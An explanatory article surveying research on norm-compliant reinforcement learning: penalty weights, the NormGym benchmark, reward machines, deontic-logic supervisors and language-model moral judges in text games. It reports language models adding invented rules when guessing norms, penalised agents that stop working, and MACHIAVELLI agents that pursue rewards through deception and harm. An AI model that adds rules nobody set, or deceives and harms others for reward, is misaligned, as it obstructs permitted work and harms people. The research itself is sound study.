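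The workshop version also shows the effect of an uncertain penalty. In it, the other agent has a 0.5 probability of failing to move on its first step, so throwing the rubbish brings an average penalty of 5 instead of 10. The weight needed to stop the throwing is 0.52. Halving the penalty alone would have doubled the threshold from 0.24 to 0.48, and the rest of the increase comes from a change in the next-best policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained a Q-learner with w = 0.71. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, its returns settled at the values already computed, 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for ethics.

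The guarantee assumes, among other things, that an ethical policy exists ("ought implies can"). No such policy exists if the agent can earn the most praise only by breaking a norm. With a norm that only forbids something, there is always a policy with the fewest violations, but it may be useless. If the customer's only door opened onto the garden, the policy with the fewest violations would be never to deliver, and the courier would learn that policy if the weight were large enough.

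The algorithm also needs a finite game and a full description of how it works, including the probability of each next state. The slowest step is computing the convex hull. If the hull contains n policies, this takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving the game once for a single reward. By then the designer has found the best compliant policy, so the weight is useful mainly if somebody else will train the agent.

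The researchers also assume that the penalties and praise are correct, and that the agent learns the best policy for the combined reward. They look for the smallest sufficient weight to disturb learning as little as possible. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) repeats this aim in its account of the method. The aim is sensible, but for the couriers even the smallest sufficient weight is too large for the beginner to learn with.

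A weighted sum can't reach every compromise on a Pareto front, but under these assumptions some weight always achieves full compliance. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several moral values at once. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has to respect safety, achievement (its own task) and comfort. The behaviour it learns depends on how the designer ranks the three.

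### A sufficient penalty that stopped agents from working

*NormGym* shows what can happen when a penalty is well above the lower limit. Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a library, where scripts control all the other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. If it breaks the norm, it is marked for one step with a red X that everyone can see.

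The 50 norms belong to four families. The 12 access norms restrict where agents may go, and one of them forbids entering a marked zone, much like the garden. The 11 procedure norms restrict how or when agents may act, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. The 16 coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag. The 11 allocation norms divide doors, seats and space among agents, for example by assigning each shirt colour its own exit.

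An agent could avoid every violation by never going anywhere. The main measure is therefore joint success, which requires the agent to reach both goals without a violation. Task success ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one goal.

An agent gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each violation. Li and colleagues chose 20 because it cancels the reward for both goals and exceeds the most an agent could save by finishing early, which is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points in a 100-step test episode. Because the game also detects every violation, an agent that maximises its reward never has a reason to prefer a forbidden route to a permitted one that reaches the same goals.

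For an agent that has just started training, however, a penalty of 20 is very high, because a single violation cancels all the reward it can get from a task. Under the norm that allows movement only on even-numbered turns, an agent that picks randomly among the four directions and waiting breaks the norm on up to 40% of its steps. It therefore loses up to 8 points per step on average, compared with 0.1 for waiting.

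Li and colleagues trained one deep Q-network per norm for a million steps in the café. They tried two designs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats its input as a plain list of numbers, while the CNN (convolutional neural network) first processes the map like an image. They also tested a denser reward, which adds 6 points for every step that brings the agent closer to its current goal and subtracts 6 for every step away from it. In new episodes on the same café layout, the results were:

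| Training reward | MLP: task success | MLP: joint success | CNN: task success | CNN: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and step cost only | 100.0% | 6.7% | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| With both penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| With both penalties and progress rewards | 39.0% | 8.7% | 54.7% | 7.3% |

The penalties eliminated most of the task success and increased compliance very little. Each percentage comes from 150 test episodes, so joint success rose from 10 episodes to 12 for the MLP and from 13 to 19 for the CNN. With only one training run per norm in each condition, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

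Many of the agents seem to have learned to stand still. With penalties, both designs waited on about 55% of steps in an average test episode, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step. Towards the end of training, the average return per 200-step episode was −25.4 for the MLP and −20.8 for the CNN, compared with −20 for an agent that waited throughout. Li and colleagues suggest that waiting may explain the low task success. This fits the upper limit well, though the collision penalty may also have contributed. Nearly two thirds of test episodes included a collision, so some agents were still moving.

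The differences between norm families support the same conclusion. The MLP's joint success was 33.3% on access norms and zero on all others. The CNN's was 44.4% on access norms, 9.1% on allocation norms and zero on the rest. Early in training, an agent incurs the penalty only at certain places under an access norm, but almost anywhere under some procedure norms. Access norms are probably also easier to learn, because whether a step is allowed depends only on where it leads.

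The progress rewards got many agents moving again. Four steps towards the goal earned 24 points, more than the penalty for one violation. But joint success barely changed for the MLP and fell from 19 episodes to 11 for the CNN. One likely reason is that the progress reward did not depend on the norm. When an agent could choose its exit, the reward measured its distance to doors in general, regardless of which door the norm allowed. Li and colleagues had placed the agents' seats so that the most convenient door was a forbidden one. The reward could therefore lead an agent straight to it.

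The agents' learned behavior also transferred poorly to other layouts, where joint success was at most 4.0%. The agents that reached 4.0% had trained without penalties.

### A penalty does not name the rule

An agent can learn from a penalty that a rule was broken, but not which one. Suppose a courier loses 12 points as it steps onto the lawn. It is carrying a red parcel, another courier is in front of it, and the turn number is divisible by three. The rule might concern the lawn, the parcel, the distance between couriers or the timing. If the team shares the penalty, another courier may have broken the rule. To identify the rule and the offender, the courier has to compare many steps that differ in these respects, including steps that brought no penalty.

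An agent learns only one yes-or-no answer from each sanction or lack of one. Even with a list of the 50 norms in *NormGym*, it would need at least six such answers to be sure of identifying the right norm, because five answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities. The deep Q-networks had no list and had to find the relevant pattern in an input of 553 to 585 numbers, and they lost 20 points each time an experiment broke the norm.

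Li and colleagues also tested language models on the same problem, without retraining them for the main comparison. The models received a picture of the scene and a text that described the task and the points, including the 20-point penalty, but not the norm. Over 200 steps in the café, they acted, watched the others and kept revising a written guess about the norm. They kept their final guess for the test episodes.

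Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3% joint success, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0%. None of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%. Opus 5 did nearly as well on unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3%. Its success rate on the task itself was 95.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was working out the norms, since it reached 90.7% compliance once the researchers told it what they were. Compliance rose most for the queueing norms, from 20.8% to 91.7%. Task success also rose, from 86.3% to 99.7%.

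This comparison doesn't show that a written rule would have helped the deep Q-networks, which can't process text. But a designer who knows the norm can often supply the missing information in another form. For example, a courier whose map marks the garden has far less to learn than one that sees only coordinates and penalties.

The models' written guesses show how they misread the evidence. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but it revised its guess only after a sanction for one of its own moves. The models' guesses typically improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after permitted behaviour. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the violations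 continued after that.

Even correct guesses often included invented rules. For a queue that had to bend to the left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required way out and several areas to avoid. In its final guesses, 43% of the rules had no basis in the actual norm, and another 29% only repeated the instructions. Unnecessary rules don't count as violations, but they can make an agent take detours or avoid harmless places.

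People used the evidence differently. Most of Li and colleagues' 50 participants reported learning from watching others or from both watching and their own mistakes. Joint success was 88.0%, but this counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but doesn't measure how well they usually do.

To train the missing skill, the researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They rewarded the model for each correct answer instead of subtracting points for violations. For example, it earned a reward when it chose a good permitted move or recognised whether another agent's move broke the norm. Training on both tasks raised joint success from zero to 13.7%. A version trained only to judge other agents' moves improved from 53.4% to 79.9% accuracy on that task, but its joint success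 stayed at zero.

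## Deciding what counts as a violation

In *NormGym*, a script reports every violation, so the agent receives each penalty exactly when it should. The script for the garden is easy to write because it only has to compare a courier's coordinates with the fence's position. Norms about how players treat one another are harder to code. An example would be giving way to a teammate at a depot gate that only one courier can pass at a time.

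### Coding a courtesy

The programmer has to replace "at the gate" with a distance. If only a teammate on the next square counts, a courier can avoid the penalty by rushing through while the teammate is still two squares away. If anyone within five squares counts, the courier has to wait for a teammate who is staying by the wall to sort parcels.

The code must also define how long a courier has to wait. If the requirement is three steps, a courier can wait that long and then push past its teammate. If it must wait until the teammate has gone through, two couriers who meet at the gate may wait for each other forever. When the penalty for going first exceeds the 30 points that their two deliveries would earn the team, neither has a reason to move, and the detector records no violations.

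A priority rule can end the deadlock, but it also rewards unwanted behavior. Giving priority to the first to arrive rewards racing to the gate, and giving it to couriers with parcels rewards holding on to a parcel instead of delivering it. Emergencies need an exception, perhaps for couriers delivering medicine, but this gives every courier a reason to carry medicine at all times.

Designers also have to choose whether to penalize a violation once or at every step it lasts. If they penalize it once, a courier that is already blocking the gate can stay there without further penalty. Penalizing every step makes the penalty for blocking the gate for ten steps ten times as large as the penalty for shoving past someone in a single step, although players may well find the shove ruder.

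In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little define violations of twelve norms in a supermarket game. A separate piece of code monitors each norm before and after every action. Some norms, such as the one against leaving with unpaid food, are easy to check against the game's records. Others need thresholds for distance and time. A shopper blocks the exit by standing too close to it for too long, and abandons a cart by being too far from it for too long. Each monitor also defines what counts as a new violation.

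In one test, an agent had to find the shopping baskets. It earned 1,000 points for reaching them and lost 1 point per step and 50 per violation. After 2,500 training episodes, it reached the baskets in all 100 further episodes. An agent trained on the whole shopping trip sometimes committed more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

### Event detectors

It helps to separate detecting an event from deciding how much to penalize it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a labelling function that detects events. The function takes the state before an action, the action itself and the state afterwards, and returns every statement on a fixed list that is now true. In the paper's example, a robot moves around an office containing decorations that break if it steps on them, and the list includes "at the coffee machine", "at the office" and "on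 a decoration".

Because the detector receives the action as well as the two states, it can distinguish some accidents from deliberate acts. A courier that chose to step north into the garden has trespassed, but one that chose to wait and still ended up on the lawn was probably pushed. However, the detector can use only what the game records. If two couriers collide while both are walking towards the gate, their positions and actions may not show who was at fault.

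### Norms that depend on earlier events

Suppose the courier who reached the gate first has priority. Two couriers stand on opposite sides of it, and the state records their positions but not their arrival times. Going through is a violation only if the teammate arrived first, but the state and action are the same either way. The penalty is therefore not a function of the state and action, so the problem is no longer Markov.

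A learner that cannot tell who arrived first cannot learn the norm at any penalty weight λ. Suppose going through at once is worth 3 points more than waiting, the teammate arrived first half of the time, and going in those cases incurs a penalty of λ. On average, going is then worth 3 − λ/2 points more than waiting, so the learner always goes if λ is below 6 and always waits, even when it has priority, if λ is above 6.

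The remedy is to give the agent the missing memory. A reward machine, as Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, is a finite set of states with two rules. One gives the machine's next state for each combination of events, and the other gives the reward. A simple machine for a gate shared by two couriers could look like this, from the point of view of one of them:

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
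|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody first | Teammate arrives | Teammate first | 0 |
| Nobody first | Courier arrives | Courier first | 0 |
| Teammate first | Teammate goes through | Nobody first | 0 |
| Teammate first | Courier goes through | Nobody first | −λ |
| Courier first | Courier goes through | Nobody first | 0 |

The courier now learns a value for each combination of game state and machine state, so it has separate estimates for standing at the gate with "teammate first" and with "courier first". Any λ above 3 makes it wait in the first case and go in the second. The reward depends only on the combined state, the action and the next combined state, so ordinary Q-learning works again.

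Writing the machine also exposes gaps in the norm. The rule for the next state must cover every combination of events, including one the table leaves out, in which both couriers arrive in the same step. The programmer has to decide how to break the tie.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. It can enforce "no more than three trespasses" with a state for each number of trespasses so far, but in a game with no end it could not enforce a norm that no courier may go first more often than its teammate. The number of combined states also grows quickly with the number of norms. If the depot had ten gates, each with its own three-state machine, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of machine states for every state of the game.

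Someone other than the agent's designer may want to impose such a norm. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this, named after the devices that droid owners in *Star Wars* use to limit what their droids do. An authority writes its rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An algorithm translates each rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the agent's progress towards satisfying the rule. The agent sees the automaton's current state and receives extra reward when it satisfies the rule.

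In their example, a robot at a party must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot can tell where people are, but only the bolt has information about how old they are and what they have already had. The researchers prove that the agent can still learn to conform as far as possible, because learning with the bolt is equivalent to learning in an ordinary Markov decision process with the automata's states added. The bolt requires no model of the agent or the world, but it does require a rough estimate of how large the agent's own rewards are. The researchers leave open how to scale the extra reward, so the designer still has to choose a weight.

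Programmers don't always have to write the reward machine by hand. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn one from observed rewards, without a predefined list of events. Noisy rewards make this harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that a standard machine gives a fixed reward for each transition, so it cannot represent rewards that vary by chance. Penalties vary by chance when, for example, a detector misses half of all trespasses.

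### A supervisor that reasons about rules

An automaton can keep track of what happened, but definitions and exceptions are awkward to express in one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates this with traffic rules. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, a program has to encode what counts as safe, that turning right counts as proceeding, and that the permission overrides the prohibition.

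Neufeld uses two types of norm. A regulative norm states what an agent must, may or must not do. A constitutive norm states that one thing counts as another, for example that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. A program called a normative supervisor translates the current state into a list of facts, adds the norms, and passes both to a theorem prover, which works out what follows from them.

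The prover uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that further information can override a conclusion. For the gate, the rules might be:

- A courier normally has to give way to a waiting teammate.
- Carrying medicine to a patient counts as an emergency.
- In an emergency, the duty to give way does not apply.

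The last rule is a defeater, which blocks another rule's conclusion without proving anything itself. The programmer can use defeaters to add exceptions without rewriting the original rule.

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a version of "Vegan Pac-Man". The rules oblige Pac-Man to be benevolent, rather than directly forbidding him to eat the ghosts, which are worth points. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Further rules define eating as moving into a ghost's cell while the ghost is scared. Ghosts become scared when Pac-Man eats a power pellet.

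After each action, the supervisor checks whether it can prove from the rules that the action was forbidden. If so, the agent receives a fixed punishment, which updates its separate Q-function for violations. The supervisor can also remove forbidden actions during play, before the agent chooses.

The first game had a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost. Winning was worth 500 points, losing cost 500 and eating the ghost earned 200. After 9,000 training episodes, Neufeld tested each agent in 1,000 games:

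| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the score | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained on the score, filtered in play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with punishments | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Trained with punishments, filtered in play | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the first agent from eating ghosts but made it play badly, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating them and the filter only intervened at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back. An agent trained with punishments can plan a permitted route from the start.

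With punishments alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Most of these violations must have been avoidable, because with the filter the agent committed almost none and won slightly more often. The one remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man ate the power pellet just as it ran into the ghost.

In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, enforcing the norm with punishments reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from about 1.67 to 0.03 and lowered the average score from 1,546 to 1,228. The share of games won hardly changed.

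Neufeld then added a rule that permitted eating the blue ghost. In the small game, this restored the original behaviour exactly. In the larger maze, the agent kept avoiding both ghosts, even though the supervisor applied the exception correctly. The agent's input included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colours, so it couldn't learn to treat them differently. After Neufeld split this input by colour, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones.

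### Why the size of the punishment did not matter

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies count as ethical. Suppose, for example, that the courier keeps a separate tally of punishments, and that the garden route brings one violation and the street route none. The routes are worth −1 and 0 with a punishment of 1, and −100 and 0 with a punishment of 100, so the street is better either way. In general, changing the punishment multiplies every policy's tally by the same positive number, so the policy with the smallest total punishment stays the same.

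This works because the tally doesn't include the game score. One of Neufeld's agents minimises punishments first and uses the score only to choose among the remaining actions, so the size of the punishment doesn't matter. Another uses a weighted sum of the two Q-functions and relies on the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a large enough weight exists, but someone still has to find that weight for the chosen punishment.

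The proof also applies only to ideal policies, not to what an agent learns in limited time. The agents in the small game still ate ghosts, and a different punishment might have changed how quickly they learned to stop.

### Duties after a violation, and conflicts between norms

Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only once an agent has broken a norm. For example, couriers must stay out of the garden, but a courier that enters anyway should keep to the path and not trample the flowers.

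Neufeld's supervisor cannot handle such duties well. Suppose the courier can stay outside, walk in along the path or walk in across the flower bed. The logic assumes that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to stay outside strictly forbids both ways of entering. This strict conclusion defeats the weaker rule that prefers the path, so both ways receive the same punishment and the courier has no reason to avoid the flowers. Neufeld suggests grading the punishment by how much of the rule system an action violates. A reward machine would do better in this case because it could have a state for "already inside" and add a further penalty for each step on the flowers.

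Norms can also conflict. Neufeld's rules can rank norms by priority, and an agent that follows the higher-priority norm counts as fully compliant. This seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but it is less appropriate when the agent caused the conflict. For example, a courier that promises two customers the same delivery slot has to break one promise. If the other promise has priority, the supervisor doesn't punish the courier, so the courier doesn't learn to stop making conflicting promises.

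If every available action breaks a norm, the agent has to choose the least bad one. An earlier version of the supervisor scored the actions by how much of the rule system they violated and recommended those that violated the least. Scheutz and Little describe another approach, by Kasenberg and Scheutz, which gives each norm a weight and minimises the total weight of the norms broken, but was feasible only in small settings.

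Weighting norms and ranking them can lead to different choices. Suppose a courier must break either one serious norm with a weight of 3 or two minor norms with a weight of 2 each. If the weights are added, the courier should break the serious norm, because 3 is less than 4. Under a strict ranking, it should break the two minor ones.

### Weighing several stakeholders' arguments

So far a single authority has written the rules, but people affected by an agent often disagree about exceptions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz combines their views in an architecture called π-NoCCHIO. It represents each stakeholder with an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the situation into arguments and records which arguments defeat which.

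In one example, a taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to let customers in and out, except when the taxi is out of service. The police's avatar rejects this exception on high-speed roads and where a parking space is nearby.

The program first discards arguments that don't apply in the current situation. It accepts those that nothing attacks, rejects whatever they attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. If a taxi in service stops on the road beside an almost empty car park, nothing attacks the parking argument, which defeats the taxi exception. The norm therefore applies, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. On an ordinary road with no parking nearby, the exception would hold.

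If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders can decide which one prevails. If the norm's status is still undecided, the program treats the norm as not applying, so the agent's action doesn't count as a violation of it. A designer may not want this for a serious norm.

As in Neufeld's method, the agent first narrows its choice to the actions expected to lead to the fewest violations overall, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. It does the same when every available action breaks a norm. A filter that ignored later violations might allow a harmless-looking step that makes a serious violation inevitable.

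Alcaraz tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where a taxi collects a passenger and takes them to a building. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger waited on the road, and another, worth 5 points less, could board at a parking spot. After 2 million training steps, the agent scored 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It lost the other 2 because its clock advanced only every five steps, so it could not determine exactly when the taxi's service would begin and the exception for stopping would apply.

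A second version removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty and paid part of the reward at pick-up. The agent scored the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation, though it did so by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. In a third version, a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite the exception, and the agent adapted.

These results show that an agent can learn from verdicts reached by argument, but not that the arguments improve the verdicts, because Alcaraz wrote both avatars and compared only two variants of the same agent. Each norm tested involved at most three arguments besides the norm itself, so a few lines of ordinary code could have expressed the same exceptions. The method would probably be more useful where stakeholders write their own rules and nobody has a complete list of exceptions.

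### Reusing norms in another game

Writing rules would take less effort if the same ones worked in several games. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, tried this by writing norms about roles instead of particular objects. In their "store" institution, a buyer must pick up the right goods and then pay for them at the right place. A separate mapping, called a grounding, specifies that the buyer is the robot Robby and the goods are a battery.

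At any time each norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral, and the program can reward changes from one status to another. The researchers warn that fixed rewards for these changes can mislead an agent, because it might break one norm about the order of events and still collect rewards for all the later norms. They therefore stopped these rewards after any violation, or restarted the episode.

The researchers also described the robot's surroundings in terms of roles, which reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39. In a store with 13 items, only 1 of 10 training runs succeeded with the full input, while almost all succeeded with the shorter one. When they changed the goods from a battery to a drill, the robot bought the drill without retraining.

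Tomic and colleagues then moved the policy to a factory, where a slower robot had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and leave it at a hatch. Lifting the box corresponded to picking up goods, and leaving it at the hatch corresponded to paying. The robot succeeded in most episodes without further training, whereas robots trained from scratch in the factory made no significant progress in 4 million steps.

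This transfer is impressive, but apart from a tiny penalty for each step, the robot's reward depended only on complying with the norms, so it never had to give up points to comply. A garden norm with a different grounding could protect a playground in another town, but the old weight might be too small if the shortcut there saved more time. A person also has to judge whether the new situation has the same structure.

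### Reasons and omissions

Explicit rules let people inspect the standard before training starts. For example, a gardener can read the conditions for trespassing and object to one of them. The rules can also help after an accident. Alcaraz suggests removing the avatars from the finished taxi to protect stakeholders' private information, then reconnecting them if an investigator needs to know which norms applied.

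However, the rules explain the supervisor's verdicts, not the agent's choices. As Scheutz and Little point out, an agent trained only on penalties has no representation of the norms and cannot cite them as reasons. A courier may stay out of the garden because its value estimates there are low, possibly for reasons unrelated to the norm. An agent that uses explicit norms to choose its actions can give the actual reason for an action, such as that it had to pay before leaving the store.

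The main drawback of explicit rules is the work of writing them and keeping them complete. When Neufeld introduced the orange ghost, the definition of a person needed another rule. Without it, the supervisor would have allowed Pac-Man to eat that ghost, because it punishes only actions that can be proved forbidden from the rules. Neufeld also warns that matching the agent's inputs to the norms by hand may be infeasible in complex games. A trained classifier could classify cases that nobody listed, but its standard would be harder to inspect.

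Scheutz and Little avoid much of the hand-coding by learning rules from demonstrations. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, the agent may choose among them and treats all others as forbidden. In the basket task, the learned rules allowed only one action in 278 of 349 states, and the agent completed the task almost every time from the start of training.

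But the method can't distinguish a norm from a habit. If every demonstrator walked around the garden because the customers happened to live on that side, the agent would conclude that the garden was forbidden. The method also works only if actions always have the expected result. A courier pushed into the garden would be in a state no demonstrator had visited, with no permitted way to leave.

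## Language models as judges of game actions

A language model trained on moral judgements could save designers much of the work of writing rules. It takes a short description of an action, such as "I take the old man's lamp", and returns a score for how wrong the action is, so nobody has to program what counts as theft in that game. For the couriers, the designer would need only a sentence such as "I walk across the gardener's flower beds", whereas a coded detector needs the fence's coordinates.

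Researchers have mostly tested language models as judges in text games because the scenes and actions are already in words, so nothing else has to describe them for the model.

The designer can subtract the judge's score from the reward, like any other norm term, or use policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent chooses among its actions. Suppose a courier at the gate values the garden at 20 and the street at 15. If the judge flags the step into the garden, the program subtracts 10 from that step's value at the moment of choice. The courier then compares 10 with 15 and takes the street, even if it has never lost a point for trespassing. Early in training, a large subtraction also causes fewer problems than a large penalty, because it makes flagged steps unattractive without lowering the agent's reward, and so gives the agent no new reason to stand still at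 the depot.

### A judge trained on a children's comic

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a judge from earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so every description comes with a label. The judge correctly classified up to 90% of the comic's descriptions, and 83% and 85% of those in two other text collections it had not been trained on.

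The researchers built three small text worlds:

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy teammates along the way. Neither affects the points.
- In Superhero World, the hero has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.
- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns points for stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps somebody, one form stops being worth anything.

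The judge needs full sentences, so crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and the program picked one at random at every step.

Al Nahian and colleagues describe policy shaping as more effective than summing the two rewards. However, every reward variant they report results for multiplies the game's reward by the judge's score rather than adding the two. Their policy-shaping agent multiplies its own preference for each action by the judge's score before choosing one.

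In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent learned to earn the maximum points. The agent trained on points alone favoured the violent route to the robber. The agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time. Policy shaping clearly outperformed the other methods only in Clerk World, where its agent helped two to six times as often as theirs. That agent earned about 40% of the highest score, while the agents with multiplied rewards helped almost nobody.

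Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost points. A simpler explanation is that the formula multiplies the judge's score by the points earned, and helping a customer earns no points at that moment, so the product is zero. In Superhero World, the peaceful and violent actions probably completed parts of the task and so earned points that the judge's score could raise or lower. An added norm term could have rewarded the clerk for helping, so the experiment doesn't show that policy shaping works better than adding a norm term to the task reward.

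The policy-shaping formula can make a bad action more attractive, because an agent's raw preferences can be negative. If the preference for an action is −2 and the judge's score is −1, the product is +2. Subtracting a constant avoids this.

The judge's ratings also depended heavily on wording. Averaged over the descriptions, it rated only 5 of 36 actions as more likely wrong than right: beating the informant and the four moves of walking north, south, east and west. It rated shooting the robbers, annoying teammates and taking money as more acceptable than not. When the researchers trained agents on one set of descriptions at a time, two of the three sets led to mostly peaceful play in Superhero World and the other led to a mixture. Similarly, a courier could get different verdicts for the same steps if they were described as "I cut through the garden" or "I hurry to the customer".

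### Twenty-five annotated adventure games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code. They labelled every passage in which something morally relevant happens, recording whether it is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An action counts as immoral if it has a bad side, even if something else justifies it.

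The games' points match ordinary morality poorly. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were labeled immoral. One scene awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another awards none for helping an old man.

The agents did not learn from these labels. Their judge was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained on everyday moral questions from a collection called ETHICS. A second language model, GPT-2, proposed commands for each scene, and the agent learned a Q-value for each one. The program put "I" in front of the command and a full stop after it, gave the sentence to the judge, and adjusted the value:

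adjusted value = Q(s, a) − k, if the judge's score is above a threshold
adjusted value = Q(s, a), otherwise

With k = 10, this effectively banned flagged commands. The researchers also used the judge to adjust the reward, subtracting 0.5 points whenever the agent took a flagged action. To see how much a better judge would help, they repeated both versions with the true labels instead of the judge's.

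Each agent started at five different points in every game, which makes 125 runs per method. In the results below, immorality is the total severity of the harmful acts towards others in an episode:

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on points alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Judge in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
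| Judge in policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels in policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the judge lowered immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. Hendrycks and colleagues also give the reduction as 64%, apparently because they divided the difference by 1.90 rather than 3.13. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but about half of the total reduction came from two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*.

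They conclude that a judge can improve conduct without sacrificing performance. That is true of these agents, but none of them completed even 4% of a game on average. The human walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm and still have an immorality score of 14.12, so finishing the games probably requires a good deal of immoral action. An agent able to finish would have to choose between scoring points and following norms, a conflict these agents hardly ever faced.

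### Why the judge did less in the reward

The judge worked slightly better in policy shaping than in the reward. The difference was much larger with the true labels, which removed 96% of the immorality through policy shaping but only 60% through the reward penalty.

The comparison favored policy shaping, which used a constant large enough to effectively ban immoral actions, whereas the reward penalty was only 0.5. An immoral action that gained even one point was still worth taking after the penalty. A larger penalty might have closed much of the gap between the two methods, or it might have stopped the agents from playing, as the penalties in *NormGym* seem to have done.

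Whatever the penalty, an agent that learns from penalties has to commit a violation, or something its network treats as similar, before it can learn to avoid it. The 25 adventures average about 200 usable objects each, so the agent will keep meeting new ways to do harm. Policy shaping consults the judge before each action, so it can prevent a murder the first time one is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues found that policy shaping lowered the rate of immoral actions throughout training.

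The reward also has the advantage that the program can compute it after the action, when the consequences are known. For example, "I pull the lever" sounds harmless until the next line of the story says that someone was standing under the gate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

In their experiments the judge had even less information, because it received the command without the scene. A courier's command "I go north" is the same on the street and at the garden gate, so the judge would have to flag both or neither, whatever it had learned about trespassing. A designer can add the scene to the judge's input, but the text still has to indicate that the garden is private. Training on general morality also doesn't teach a judge purely local rules, such as the one in *NormGym* that allowed movement only on even-numbered turns.

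In another variant, when the program subtracted ten times the judge's raw score instead of using a threshold, immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. Without a threshold, small and mostly meaningless differences in score influence every choice. If the judge gives one harmless step 0.3 and another 0.1, the first loses 2 points relative to the second, which could easily lead the agent to choose the worse step.

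The other variant replaced the moral judge with a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. Total immorality was higher, at 2.44, but the worst acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. A designer who cares mainly about preventing the worst acts might prefer this judge, although both rates are very small.

### MACHIAVELLI and the price of good conduct

In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks each action from a menu, so an agent doesn't have to guess which commands the game will accept. Labels mark thirteen kinds of violation, including deception, killing, and trespassing. They also measure how much power the player gains and how much the player harms others' well-being. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails achieved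 the most goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

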